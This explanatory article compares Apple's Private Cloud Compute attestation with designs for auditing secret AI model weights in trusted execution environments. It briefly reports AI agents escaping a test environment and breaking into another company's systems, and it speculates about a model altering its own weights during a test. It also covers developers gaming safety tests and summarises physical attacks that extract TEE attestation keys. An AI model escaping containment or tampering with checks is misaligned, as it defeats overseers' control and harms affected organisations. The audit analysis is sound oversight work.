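# Apple's Private Cloud Compute and what it can teach audits of secret AI models

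## Apple's system and the problem of auditing secret weights

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the server system that Apple built for Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on the iPhone, iPad and Mac. Small AI models run on the device itself. When a request needs a larger model than the device can hold, the device sends it to a PCC server, which runs the model and returns the answer. PCC is unusual because the user's device checks what software a server runs before sending it anything, and because Apple publishes that software so that outsiders can look for faults in it. Researchers who study the auditing of AI companies work with similar techniques, because an auditor may also have to rely on somebody else's computer. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) likens part of its design to Apple's.

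Apple prefers end-to-end encryption for its most sensitive services, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. With iMessage, for example, Apple's servers can only pass along encrypted messages, not read them. A language model has to read a request to answer it, so end-to-end encryption cannot protect the request in the same way. *Private Cloud Compute*, the Apple post that introduced the system, acknowledges that the user's words must exist in readable form somewhere in a data centre. The design problem is to make that place safe.

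Ordinary cloud services give outsiders no good way to check that it is. A provider may promise to keep no logs of what users type, and the next version of its software may start logging by mistake. An engineer who rushes to back up a failing server may copy user data along with everything else, and a criminal who steals that engineer's password can do the same on purpose. Even if a provider used nothing but open-source software, a phone would have no widely deployed means of telling whether the server at the other end ran an unmodified copy. Apple therefore set five requirements for PCC:

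1. Stateless computation: a server uses the data in a request only to answer that request, and keeps none of it afterwards.
2. Enforceable guarantees: technical means, and not company policy, hold the privacy promises in place.
3. No privileged runtime access: Apple's staff have no special way into a running server that would get around those promises, even during an outage.
4. Non-targetability: an attacker who wants one particular person's data has to attack the whole system, which makes detection more likely.
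5. Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers in use run that same software.

The first of these depends on what Apple uses the servers for. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that a system can plausibly forget user data if it only runs a finished model, whereas training a model on the data would retain some of it. Willison (2024) found enforceable guarantees and verifiable transparency the most impressive part, because they address later changes to the company's code, which a single inspection cannot.

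Apple announced PCC on 10 June 2024. On 24 October 2024 it released its research tools, described in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. The main one is the Virtual Research Environment, which runs the PCC server software in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple also published a security guide and source code for some components, and offered rewards of up to $1 million to anyone who found a serious flaw. On 8 June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced the extension of PCC to Google Cloud under the same five requirements.

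### Weights, hashes, signatures and sealed machines

A trained AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, which are called weights. To answer a question, a computer converts it into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and converts the result into words. RAND, the American research institute, uses "weights" for all the parameters that a model learns in training, and calls them the crown jewels of a developer's work. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training an advanced commercial model at tens of millions of dollars. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original file in place, but gets the product of that spending and can run the model without the developer's safety filters.

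A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function computes a string of fixed length from an input of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives 64 characters whether the input is a single word or a terabyte of weights. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing one bit of the input changes the hash completely. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a large unknown file from its hash, or to construct two files with the same hash. So if $W$ and $W'$ are two files of weights and $H(W) = H(W')$, it is safe to conclude that $W = W'$ without having seen either. A developer can therefore share the hash of its weights without revealing anything useful about them. The hash doesn't show where the file came from or whether the model in it is any good. Engineers call the hash of software or data that a machine loads a "measurement".

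A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and any change to the message makes the check fail. A valid signature shows who vouches for a statement, but the statement may still be false. How far to trust it therefore depends largely on who holds the private key and how well they guard it.

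A trusted execution environment, or TEE, uses both hashes and signatures. On an ordinary server, the operator can read a customer's data in memory, or run a different program from the one the customer asked for and pass off the output as genuine. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) calls these violations of privacy and of veracity. A TEE is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator; Schnabl and colleagues describe it as a small shielded computer inside a computer. The chip encrypts everything the TEE holds in memory with a fresh key that the operator's software cannot read. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement of the hashes of the software inside, using a key that traces back to secrets the manufacturer put into the chip. The customer compares these hashes with those of the software it expects, and sends its data only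 if they match. Apple's PCC servers, which it calls nodes, serve the same purpose with an entire machine.

Trask and colleagues say that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the guarantees. This slightly overstates the protection, since an undiscovered flaw in the chip would also break them without any collusion, and Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on TEEs. Even if the hardware is secure, an attestation only identifies the software and doesn't show that it behaves properly. If the program inside the TEE accepts remote logins, for example, an administrator can log in after the chip has signed the attestation. Somebody still has to read the code, or have good reason to trust those who did.

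Purely mathematical methods would avoid the need to trust a chip. Zero-knowledge proofs, for example, let one party prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. They are orders of magnitude slower for running AI models, according to Schnabl and colleagues, so most practical proposals for large models are based on hardware.

### A secret test on secret weights

Suppose a regulator (a public body or an auditor acting for it) wants to know whether a new AI model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer, the company that trained the model, keeps the weights secret. The regulator has written a few hundred questions and wants to keep them secret too.

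Its main reason is that questions which reach the developer can end up in the training data. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the result to an exam whose questions the student has already seen. This often happens by accident. Trask and colleagues cite strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in roughly half of 31 models. In a test for dangerous abilities, the developer wants a low score, and if it had the questions, it could train the model to refuse exactly those without changing how it answers similar ones. The questions may also be dangerous in themselves, since a good test of weapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge.

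Letting the developer see the test in advance may help auditors find more. After an early outside audit of one of Anthropic's models, the company's staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known the approach beforehand. Bucknall and colleagues, who quote the remark, reply that auditors could get most of that help from better information about the model, and that independence is worth some wasted effort. It may not be worth it when the parties trust each other, but a regulator cannot assume that trust.

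The regulator could demand the weights and run the test on its own computers, but it would then have to guard them against the same thieves as well as the developer does. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists model theft among seven kinds of security risk that come with outside access. The paper covers only private evaluators. A state that holds the weights could also use the model for purposes unrelated to the audit, including hacking. Developers seldom give evaluators their weights. Some evaluators do get direct access for certain high-stakes tests, but according to Trask and colleagues they tend to be people with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees. Trask and colleagues know of no outsider who has received an unencrypted copy of frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret.

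The developer could also run the test itself and report the score. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this companies "checking their own homework". Usually it takes a milder form, in which the auditor sends its questions over the internet to the developer's servers and reads the answers. This is only somewhat better, because the auditor cannot tell whether the developer kept the questions or which model answered them. Some developers offer not to retain data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an auditor could verify this. A cautious model does well in a safety audit and a more obliging one may sell better, so a developer has a commercial reason to show the auditor the cautious model and deploy the other.

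Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to detect when a car was on a test stand, and it cut emissions only then. An AI developer doesn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and the machine is in its own building.

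Under existing arrangements, a company keeps a lot of control over outside investigations, even after a serious incident. In 2026, autonomous AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

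Goyal and colleagues used simulated auditors to try to measure how far extra queries can make up for a regulator's limited access to a model. In one experiment, they trained 1,500 small classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) and had the auditor judge whether a developer had reported a classifier's real response to a query or its response to some other input. Access to the classifier's internal layers was decisive. When the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people, extra queries and computing power mattered more than access. The numbers from these toy models shouldn't be applied to frontier systems, but it is plausible that extra queries help an auditor measure an honest developer's model more precisely and do much less to expose a dishonest developer.

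Another option, which Bucknall and colleagues consider, is a neutral intermediary who sees everything, but both sides would have to agree on someone to trust with their secrets. A TEE is meant to let a machine fill that role. Trask and colleagues explain the idea with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. They agree on a short program that takes in two numbers, outputs the name of the richer person and deletes everything. One of them starts it in a TEE, and both check the attestation before sending in their numbers. In an audit, the developer would send in encrypted weights, the regulator would send in an encrypted test, and the program would output a score.

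### Four claims, and who has to prove them

For the score to be worth anything to the regulator, and the procedure tolerable to the developer, four claims have to hold.

- *Identity*: the weights tested are the weights deployed. This needs evidence from two places, the machine that ran the test and the servers that answer customers.
- *Integrity*: the agreed test ran unaltered, and the reported score is the one it produced. A developer who could drop the worst twenty questions, or quietly run the test ten times and report the best result, would have no need to swap the model. Trask and colleagues mention a laboratory that tried 27 private variants of its model on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer.
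- *Weight secrecy*: neither the regulator nor anyone else outside the developer obtains the weights, or enough information to reconstruct them.
- *Test secrecy*: the developer does not learn the questions, either during the test or afterwards.

Schnabl and colleagues had much the same goals, and built a prototype around the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, an open model. The prototype worked, but it was slow. Inside a TEE on rented Amazon servers, the model produced 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor without a TEE. Most of the gap arose because the prototype ran on general-purpose processors, and newer graphics chips can be part of a TEE.

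Identity and integrity call for disclosure, and the two secrecy claims forbid it. Bucknall and colleagues write this conflict in set notation. Let $P_M$ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_M$ the information that it requires from the evaluator, with $P_E$ and $R_E$ the same for the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when

$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset,$$

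that is, when each side needs something that the other wants to hide. The notation is simple, but it makes the way out easier to see: shrink what each side requires. To establish identity the regulator does not need the weights. It needs to know that two hashes match. The developer, for its part, has no need to read the questions if it can be sure that the test program will let nothing out except a score. Even the score needs some care, because a program could smuggle pieces of the weights out inside a long enough "result". In the prototype of Schnabl and colleagues the test returns a single aggregate.

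PCC solves a problem of the same family with the parts handed out differently.

| | Private Cloud Compute | Audit of secret weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds a secret | The user: the request | The developer: the weights. The regulator: the test |
| Who must prove something | Apple: its servers run the published software | The developer: identity and integrity. Whoever supplies the machine: that neither secret can leak |
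| Who checks | The user's device, before it sends data; outside researchers, who inspect the software | The regulator, before it sends the test and again when it reads the result; the developer, before it sends the weights |
| Who owns the machine | Apple, or Google for the part that runs on Google Cloud | Open to choice: the developer, the regulator or a cloud company |

In PCC, the only secret belongs to the user, who wants an answer and doesn't have to prove anything to anyone. Apple has some reason to look at the user's data, as any company with access to data does, but it has built a product on not looking and would lose a good deal if it were caught. The developer in an audit has a motive to cheat, since a product launch may depend on the score. It also knows the model better than anyone who checks it, and because one of the two secrets is its own, it can refuse to show things and give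 a plausible reason. Apple publishes the software that handles a user's request, but a developer may regard even the program that runs its model as a trade secret.

The choice of machine matters for the same reason, as the pilot that Isaac and colleagues announced shows. AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI auditing, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a TEE on Google Cloud, using questions that no model had processed before. The design kept the weights from AVERI and the questions from Google. But Google had developed the model and owned the machine, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that its services also signed and verified the attestation report, which requires the other side to trust the company more. Part of the code that ran the model was also closed to inspection. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement, but a regulator that suspected the developer of cheating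 would have less reason to accept it.

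## Attestation: how a server proves what software it runs

When a user asks an iPhone or a Mac to summarise a page of notes, the device sends the page to PCC. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) followed such a request through Apple's software and found that a background program on the device, privatecloudcomputed, sends the request and checks the server's attestation. That check relies on a series of steps that begins when the server powers up.

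### From power-on to the encrypted request

A computer starts with a small program that loads a larger one, which loads the operating system, which loads everything else, so whoever controls the first program controls the rest. On Apple's chips, the first program is the Boot ROM, which Apple writes into the silicon during manufacture so that nobody can change it later. *Apple Platform Security* (Apple, 2026) explains how the chip then checks digital signatures and loads only Apple's operating system software, a process called Secure Boot. The Secure Enclave, a small separate processor on the same chip that manages cryptographic keys, has its own Boot ROM. If the signature on its operating system is invalid, the Secure Enclave cannot be used until the chip resets. The document covers Apple's consumer devices, but PCC nodes use the same Secure Boot and Secure Enclave technology.

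The Secure Enclave also keeps a record of what it has loaded. On iPhone chips since the A13, a component called the Boot Monitor hashes each new piece of code before the Secure Enclave can run it, and adds the result to a running hash. A running hash usually follows the rule

$$r_i = H\big(r_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i)\big),$$

where $c_i$ is the $i$-th piece of code, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings end to end. The final value depends on every piece of code and on the order of loading. The chip ties some of its keys to that value, so a different operating system can't use them.

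Secure Boot only covers startup. After that, a Mac will run any program its owner installs, but a PCC node will run only code on a list, called a trust cache, that Apple has signed and approved for that particular node. The Secure Enclave loads the list, and nobody can change it while the node is running. Otherwise, a node could start with approved software, attest to it, and then load something else. The restriction also rules out just-in-time compilation, a common technique in which a program writes new machine code as it runs.

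The node also has a pair of encryption keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the Secure Enclave is built so that nobody can copy or extract the private key. The node puts its measurements and the public key into an attestation bundle, which the hardware signs. In simplified form,

$$\text{bundle} = \big(m,\; pk,\; \mathrm{Sign}_{a}(m \,\|\, pk)\big),$$

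where $m$ stands for the measurements, $pk$ for the public key and $a$ for the signing key in the hardware. Apple also issues a certificate for each node's hardware keys, and a device sends nothing to a node whose certificate it cannot validate. The signature is only as trustworthy as the party behind the signing key, and Trail of Bits objects that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys.

One signature must cover both the measurements and the public key. AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, a write-up of a 2025 talk by Jonathan Mortensen, explains that otherwise a server could present reassuring measurements and then ask the device to encrypt its data for somebody else's key. With a joint signature, swapping the key would make the check fail. A dishonest server could still pass on a sound node's whole bundle unchanged, but it couldn't read the data the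 device sends back, because only the sound node can decrypt it.

According to Apple, the measurements cover all code on the node, both the operating system and the applications that run on it, which arrive in separate packages called cryptexes. The 2026 contents list of Apple's Security Guide, which ConductAtlas recorded, includes an appendix on the bundle's contents and validation, and another on how Apple constructs a release from a node's boot ticket, the signed manifest of the software the node may start. Apple has also published the source code of CloudAttestation, the component it uses to build and check the bundles.

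When an employer wants proof that a staff member's phone is genuine, the phone's Secure Enclave produces an attestation, and Apple's servers check it against manufacturing records. The servers then issue a certificate with the properties they could confirm, so the employer relies on Apple's check. With PCC, the user's device checks the server's attestation itself. This is an improvement, although Apple also wrote the software that does the checking.

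The device can now send its request, which consists of the user's prompt, the choice of model and some settings for running it. A load balancer, which distributes work among the servers, proposes a small set of nodes. The device encrypts the request with a key $k$. It then encrypts $k$ for each proposed node that passes the check:

$$\text{send } \mathrm{Enc}_{pk}(k) \text{ only if the signature is valid and } m \in L,$$

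where $L$ is the set of releases in Apple's public log. The load balancer passes the encrypted request along but has no key to open it.

Some requests need several nodes. For example, a node running a longer task may call on tools elsewhere in PCC. The user's device doesn't check all of these machines. Instead, a node validates the attestations of other nodes on the device's behalf, which the Security Guide calls "transitive trust". This is reasonable because the validation code is part of the first node's measured software, so a device that accepts those measurements has also accepted that code. But a mistake in the code could let in a bad node without the user's device seeing its attestation.

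### Three nodes with made-up hashes

Suppose Apple has published a release in which the operating system has the hash 3f9a and the program that runs the AI model has the hash c07e. (Real hashes are much longer.) Suppose also that this program reads a settings file after startup, and that one setting makes it keep a copy of every request. A phone checks three nodes.

| | Operating system | Model program | Setting "keep copies" (not measured) | What the phone does |
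|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published release | 3f9a | c07e | – | – |
| Node A | 3f9a | c07e | off | sends the request key |
| Node B | 3f9a | 51b2 | off | sends nothing |
| Node C | 3f9a | c07e | on | sends the request key |

Node A is the normal case. On node B, somebody has altered one file of the model program. The new hash doesn't show whether the change steals data or corrects a spelling mistake in an error message, so the phone treats both changes the same way. Node C runs exactly the published software and still keeps the user's data. The hash c07e covers the instruction "if the setting is on, keep a copy", but not the value of the setting.

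The setting is invented, and Apple says its nodes have no general-purpose logging. But real PCC nodes do have settings that can change after startup. The Security Guide describes "runtime-configurable properties" and assets that Apple distributes to nodes to manage their behaviour, and it has an appendix on the programs that use such settings.

The designers can stop node C in two ways. They can include the settings in the measurement, so a node with "keep copies" switched on no longer matches, or they can delete the option from the program. A setting can only choose among things the measured code can already do, so a reviewer who considers every possible value will find the harmful one. Considering every value takes more work than reading the code as it normally runs, and may be impractical for a program with hundreds of settings.

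Dittmar and colleagues found what may be a real case of the same gap. Each device that uses PCC holds a signed credential showing that it is eligible for the service. The researchers overwrote the credential's signature with zeros, and the node still processed their request. Apple's published source code contains a check that should have caught this, but the check didn't seem to be active. Anyone who had only read the source code would have believed that it was working. A setting could explain the result, or the software in use could differ from the published source. Outsiders can't check for such a difference because they can't rebuild Apple's binaries from source. The practical harm was small, because each request still needed a valid token of another kind.

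### Approval, evidence and quality

Code signing shows who approved a piece of software. Apple signs all PCC software and says its devices will trust only software that Apple has approved, even on Google's servers. Attestation also uses signatures, but it shows an outsider what software a particular machine has loaded, whoever approved it.

Neither shows that the software is any good. Somebody has to examine it and vouch for it, as a certification body does for a lift. If Apple signed a release that mistakenly saved requests to disk, the signature would still be valid, the attestation would still be accurate, and phones would still send their data. In a short program in AI Engineer's write-up, the client accepts a hash only if it is both in the public log and on the client's own list of reviewed software. A PCC device requires only that the hash be in the public log, so it may accept a release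 that no outsider has yet read.

A developer's signature on its own software should reassure a regulator even less, because it shows only that the developer approves of the program, which the regulator would already assume.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A hash identifies a program but does not reveal its bugs. An attacker who exploits a serious bug may take control of a machine while its attestation still correctly describes the software it loaded. PCC's closed list makes such attacks harder because an intruder cannot add new programs, but the intruder may still be able to misuse the ones already there.

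Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help contain a very capable model during a test. If the model altered its own weights or the test program, they write, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. This would work only if something kept measuring the machine during the run and could stop it, because a hash computed when a program loads doesn't reflect later changes to the computer's memory.

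Software can also do something harmful by design while passing every check. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) built an example around Apple Reference Image, a system that uses PCC to help prove that a photograph came from a real camera. A PCC node needs the unencrypted picture to process it. Husain and Nguyen wrote two server programs that processed pictures in the same way, but one also computed and kept a gradient, the set of numbers used to adjust a neural network during training. Both programs were in a signed log of approved software, and a simulated client accepted both. The two programs returned identical files for each of 27 photographs.

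The gradient looks like technical debris, but it contained the picture. If the first layer of a network computes $Wx + b$ from an input $x$, the gradients for one row of $W$ and the matching entry of $b$ are

$$g_W = \delta x, \qquad g_b = \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a single number. Dividing one by the other gives back $x$, as long as $\delta$ isn't zero. From about 48 kilobytes of retained data, Husain and Nguyen recovered the 64-by-64-pixel version of a photograph that the program had used, with almost no error. A program could keep an auditor's questions in a similar disguise.

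The researchers ran the experiment on a small imitation of PCC and don't claim that Apple does this. They also put the harmful program on the approved list themselves, and someone who read its code would have had a good chance of noticing the extra step. So the result mainly shows that the client's automatic check cannot replace a person reading the code.

Behaviour that depends on the input is a particular problem for audits. Volkswagen could have provided accurate attestations of its cars' engine software and still cheated on emissions tests, because the same program ran on the test stand and on the road.

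### The regulator in the phone's place

In an audit, the regulator and the developer both do what the user's device does in PCC: they check the machine before they send it anything secret. The procedure that Trask and colleagues propose goes roughly like this:

1. One side rents and starts a TEE that runs software both sides know. This side can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
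2. The machine creates a new key pair.
3. Each side sends the machine a new random number, and gets back a signed report with the measurements, the public key and that number.
4. Each side checks the signature and compares the measurements with the ones it expected.
5. The developer sends the weights and the regulator sends the test, both encrypted so that only the attested machine can read them.
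6. The machine runs the test once both sides have approved the code, releases the result and shuts down.

The random number, called a nonce, prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describes the same option. A service with many users has a reason to avoid producing a new attestation for every request. In *OpenPcc* (2026), an open design for a similar system on standard hardware, a gateway stores signed attestations and reuses them, which reduces the added time to a few milliseconds per request. An audit needs only a few attestations, so the regulator can insist on fresh ones.

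If either side backs out after step 5, the agreed software should release nothing, and the other side's secret disappears with the machine, so neither side has to go first and trust the other to follow.

An audit can be stricter than PCC in two ways. The user's device accepts any release in Apple's log, whereas a regulator can insist on one exact set of measurements that it has agreed with the developer. The regulator can also write its own checking software, or pay someone other than the developer to write it.

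A bigger difficulty arises if the developer wants to keep the program that runs its model secret. Trask and colleagues offer a partial solution in which the attested software is a general program called PySyft, to which each side uploads its own code after startup. PySyft runs only code that both sides have approved, so attesting PySyft shows that this rule will apply to any code uploaded later. The developer may black out secret passages if the software can confirm that they call only functions on an agreed list, such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers. None of these functions can send data out of the machine, so the hidden passages can't either.

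This helps keep the test secret but does much less to protect its integrity. A passage of code that only adds and multiplies can still detect questions that look like part of a safety test and change the answers. The regulator would know that the agreed code ran, but could not inspect all of it. To rule out this kind of tampering, the regulator would need to read all the code or have the model run in open-source software. Google judged that removing all its proprietary functions for the Gemini pilot would take too much engineering work, and other developers would probably make the same argument to a regulator.

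The result also needs more protection than an answer from PCC. A user can usually see whether a summary of their notes makes sense, but a regulator who receives a score of 62% cannot tell whether someone changed it from 41% after it left the machine. The audit code should therefore sign the score with a key that the attestation covers, and include the regulator's random number in the signed message. The agreed code also has to limit the number of runs. Only the attested machine can decrypt the test, so the developer cannot secretly repeat it elsewhere and pick the best result. A developer that hosts the machine can still switch it off during a run, so the regulator should record every interrupted run and ask for an explanation.

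A failure of the hardware's security would also expose much more in an audit than in PCC. A PCC user's device encrypts each request for only a few nodes, so an attacker who breaks into one node gets a small portion of the traffic. Breaking into the audit machine may give the attacker the complete weights and all of the regulator's questions. A developer may therefore reasonably accept PCC-style hardware for its customers' requests but refuse it for its weights.

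If the hardware is sound and the regulator has read all of the code, this procedure supports three of the four audit claims well. It supports integrity because the regulator knows which code produced the score. It supports weight secrecy and test secrecy because each side releases its secret only to a machine whose code outputs only the result.

Attesting the machine that ran the test doesn't prove that customers are using the model that was tested. The developer chooses which file of weights to send to that machine. The audit code can hash the file and report the hash, say 7d1c, along with the score. The regulator then knows which weights it tested, but it still needs evidence that the servers answering customers have loaded the same weights. Trask and colleagues' procedure doesn't cover those servers, so every hash in the audit would still match if the developer served its customers a different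 model.

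## The hardware behind the proof, and who vouches for it

The checks described so far assume that the attestation key sits inside a genuine chip and that nobody has a copy. Anyone with a copy could sign whatever measurements the verifying party wants to see. In 2025, academic researchers took such a key from an Intel server and signed a report full of nonsensical measurements. The report passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an online research forum.

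A signature doesn't show where the signer keeps the key, so somebody has to vouch for the key itself. The chip maker normally does this with a certificate, which is a signature on the public half of the attestation key. The phone or the regulator then checks two signatures,

$$\mathrm{Sign}_{c}(A) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sign}_{a}(m \,\|\, pk),$$

where $a$, $m$ and $pk$ are the attestation key, the measurements and the encryption key as before, $A$ is the public key that matches $a$, and $c$ is the private key of whoever issues the certificates. The signature made with $c$ ties $a$ to a genuine chip, but only if the holder of $c$ is careful and honest. That holder could create a new key pair on a laptop, certify it and use it to sign any measurements at all, and both signatures would be valid. Engineers use the term "root of trust" for the key at the bottom of such a chain and the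 party behind it. In PCC that party is Apple, so the way Apple decides which keys to certify matters as much as the cryptography.

### From the factory to the data centre

Apple designed PCC to withstand an attacker who gets physical access to a server and has the skill to defeat some of its hardware protections, perhaps even to read data while the server is processing it. So Apple doesn't assume that its chips are unbreakable. Much of its defence consists of controlling what happens to each server before it handles any requests:

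1. At the factory, Apple makes an inventory of the server's components and takes high-resolution images of them.
2. It seals the server and activates a tamper switch.
3. When the server reaches the data centre, Apple inspects it again before anyone may prepare it for PCC.
4. Several teams at Apple cross-check data from independent sources, and an observer from outside the company monitors the process.
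5. Apple issues a certificate for the server's keys, which derive from a secret unique to that chip's Secure Enclave.

Suppose a criminal group bribes someone at a supplier to add a tiny component to a circuit board. The component should show up when Apple compares images of the board with those of a clean one. If the group instead opens a server during shipping, it has to get past the seal, the switch and the inspection on arrival. A corrupt employee at the data centre could approve the server, but the other teams would compare it with data from elsewhere. Apple aims to make an attack on many servers extremely expensive and likely to be discovered. It accepts that a small, sophisticated attack might escape notice, and relies on non-targetability to limit the damage.

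A phone checks a certificate because it can't examine pictures of a circuit board. The certificate represents all of this physical work with one signature, which doesn't show how thoroughly anyone did the work. The Security Guide has a chapter on hardware integrity, according to ConductAtlas's record of its contents, but readers still have to take Apple's word that its staff follow any procedure it describes.

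### What the outside auditor examines

An independent auditor examines whether they do. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants created the System and Organization Controls (SOC) examinations. In a SOC 3 report, a company's management states in writing whether its internal controls worked, and an auditor reports on whether they operated effectively over a given period. Apple commissioned one for what it calls the PCC Provisioning System. The examination covers how Apple prepares the nodes, keeps verifying them and protects the information inside them, and the policies and procedures behind this work.

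Each report covers twelve months, and a new one comes out every quarter. Apple's certification page, dated 20 July 2026, lists four. The earliest covers the year to 31 July 2025 and the latest the year to 30 April 2026. Consecutive reports overlap by nine months, so the four together cover 21 months. A twelve-month period lets an auditor look for evidence that staff followed the procedure on ordinary days, not just on the day of a visit. But the reports cover only past months, so a user who sent a request in May 2026 could not yet read an auditor's view of how Apple was handling its servers that month.

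Apple's reports use three of the institute's five categories of criteria: security, processing integrity and confidentiality. They omit availability and privacy. Leaving out privacy is reasonable for an examination of how Apple prepares machines, even though the product's purpose is privacy. According to the page, the auditor also did not evaluate Apple's AI services and gives no opinion on them. Apple could therefore receive a spotless report even if its server software saved every request. The people who inspect the software have to find that kind of fault.

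Apple also has outside organisations certify the security of its hardware and operating systems more generally, and the Secure Enclave has its own certifications. These help to show that a design is sound. The provisioning examination instead checks whether somebody has tampered with an individual server built to that design.

The auditor gives "reasonable assurance", the accounting term for a high level of confidence that falls short of a guarantee. This is still valuable, because cryptography cannot show that an employee actually compared two photographs. But Apple commissioned the examination and set its scope, and an auditor that reports too many problems may lose a client. A regulator that used this approach would want to choose the auditor itself.

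### Apple as its own witness

Apple makes the chips, issues the certificates and runs the service. *OpenPcc* treats this as PCC's central weakness. One of the seven properties it says a private AI service should have is "separation of trust", which requires an independent company to hold the hardware root of trust, so that no operator vouches for its own service. *OpenPcc* gives PCC no credit for this property. If Apple's hardware had a flaw, or a corrupt insider had access to Apple's certification system, no outsider could verify that Apple had dealt with the problem. Users would have to trust Apple, which PCC was meant to make unnecessary. Trail of Bits makes much the same complaint when it says that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys.

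The ranking of systems in *OpenPcc* isn't reliable. The paper says that Google's Private AI Compute, a similar service, has the same weakness as PCC because Google also runs the hardware root of trust, but its table gives Google full marks for separation of trust. (Google's service uses AMD processors as well as Google's own AI chips, which may explain the grade.) The only system with full marks in all seven columns is OpenPcc itself. The objection to PCC doesn't depend on the ranking, because it follows from how certificates work.

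If a group of insiders at Apple got hold of the certification key, they could read users' requests without changing the published software. They could create a key pair on an ordinary computer, certify it as if it belonged to a PCC node, and use it to sign the measurements of the current genuine release along with their own encryption key. The certificate and signature would be valid and the release would appear in the public log, so a phone that received this bundle would encrypt its request in a form the ordinary computer could read. Outside researchers could not discover this by studying the published software, because the computer reading the requests would not be running it.

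Apple's physical checks wouldn't catch these insiders, since their computer never goes near the factory or the inspection teams. Publishing the software wouldn't catch them either, for the reason just given, and Apple's research tools and rewards are aimed at faults in the software and the design. The outside observer could catch them, but only if it counts the certificates, compares the total with the number of servers that passed inspection, and can raise the alarm. The recurring examination could also catch them if the auditor tests the controls on who may issue a certificate. These are real protections against a few dishonest employees, but a user's phone can't check any of them, so the user has to trust the observer, the auditor and Apple's account of what they do.

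A hidden weakness in the Secure Enclave's design would be even harder to find. Images of the components can confirm that each server contains the chip Apple designed, but they would still match if Apple had designed the chip to leak its keys. An outsider cannot realistically search billions of transistors for a flaw that the chip's designers wanted to hide. Customers of Intel, AMD and Nvidia have to trust those companies about their chips in the same way. But those companies don't usually run the AI service, so a dishonest operator would need the chip maker's help as well as its own staff's.

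*OpenPcc* relies on this separation. Its prototype uses an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip, and a service run by Intel checks the evidence from both and signs a single token for the user. The user therefore has to trust Intel a great deal, since it vouches for its own processor and also judges Nvidia's evidence. However, Intel never receives the requests and has no obvious reason to want them.

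Apple's arrangement is probably good enough for someone who wants a summary of their notes. The most likely attackers are thieves, suppliers and individual employees, and the procedure is designed to stop them. In an audit, however, the regulator worries mainly about the developer itself.

### Attacks by people who have the machine

*Apple's Private Cloud Compute vs. Confidential Computing* (2025), from Edera, a company that sells cloud security software, describes PCC as hardening the server and the route to it but processing data unencrypted inside the server. Commercial TEEs instead encrypt the data in the server's memory, so that customers need not trust the server's owner. That seems to be what an audit needs, because each side could then use the other's computers.

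*Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that the makers of commercial TEEs explicitly exclude attackers with physical access from the threats they defend against. The makers assume that the cloud company guards its building and doesn't attack its own machines. Ordinary attestation lets a customer check what software the machine runs, but not whether that assumption holds.

In 2025, researchers showed that two attacks using physical equipment, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked against Intel's third-generation Xeon server processors. Intel acknowledged this in a security announcement titled *TEE.fail* (2025). A third attack, also called TEE.fail and developed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, worked against the fourth and fifth generations and the newer Xeon 6. It also worked against AMD's server processors, including a version with Ciphertext Hiding, a feature AMD had added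 to stop earlier attacks. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost less than $1,000, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time needed at about 15 minutes.

The researchers obtained secret keys, and in some cases these included the attestation keys of fully updated machines that Intel's or AMD's systems still classed as trustworthy. Nvidia's graphics chips were affected indirectly. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker with a stolen attestation key can run AI workloads on them without TEE protection while customers believe it is in place. Large AI models run on such chips, so an audit of a frontier model would probably depend on them too.

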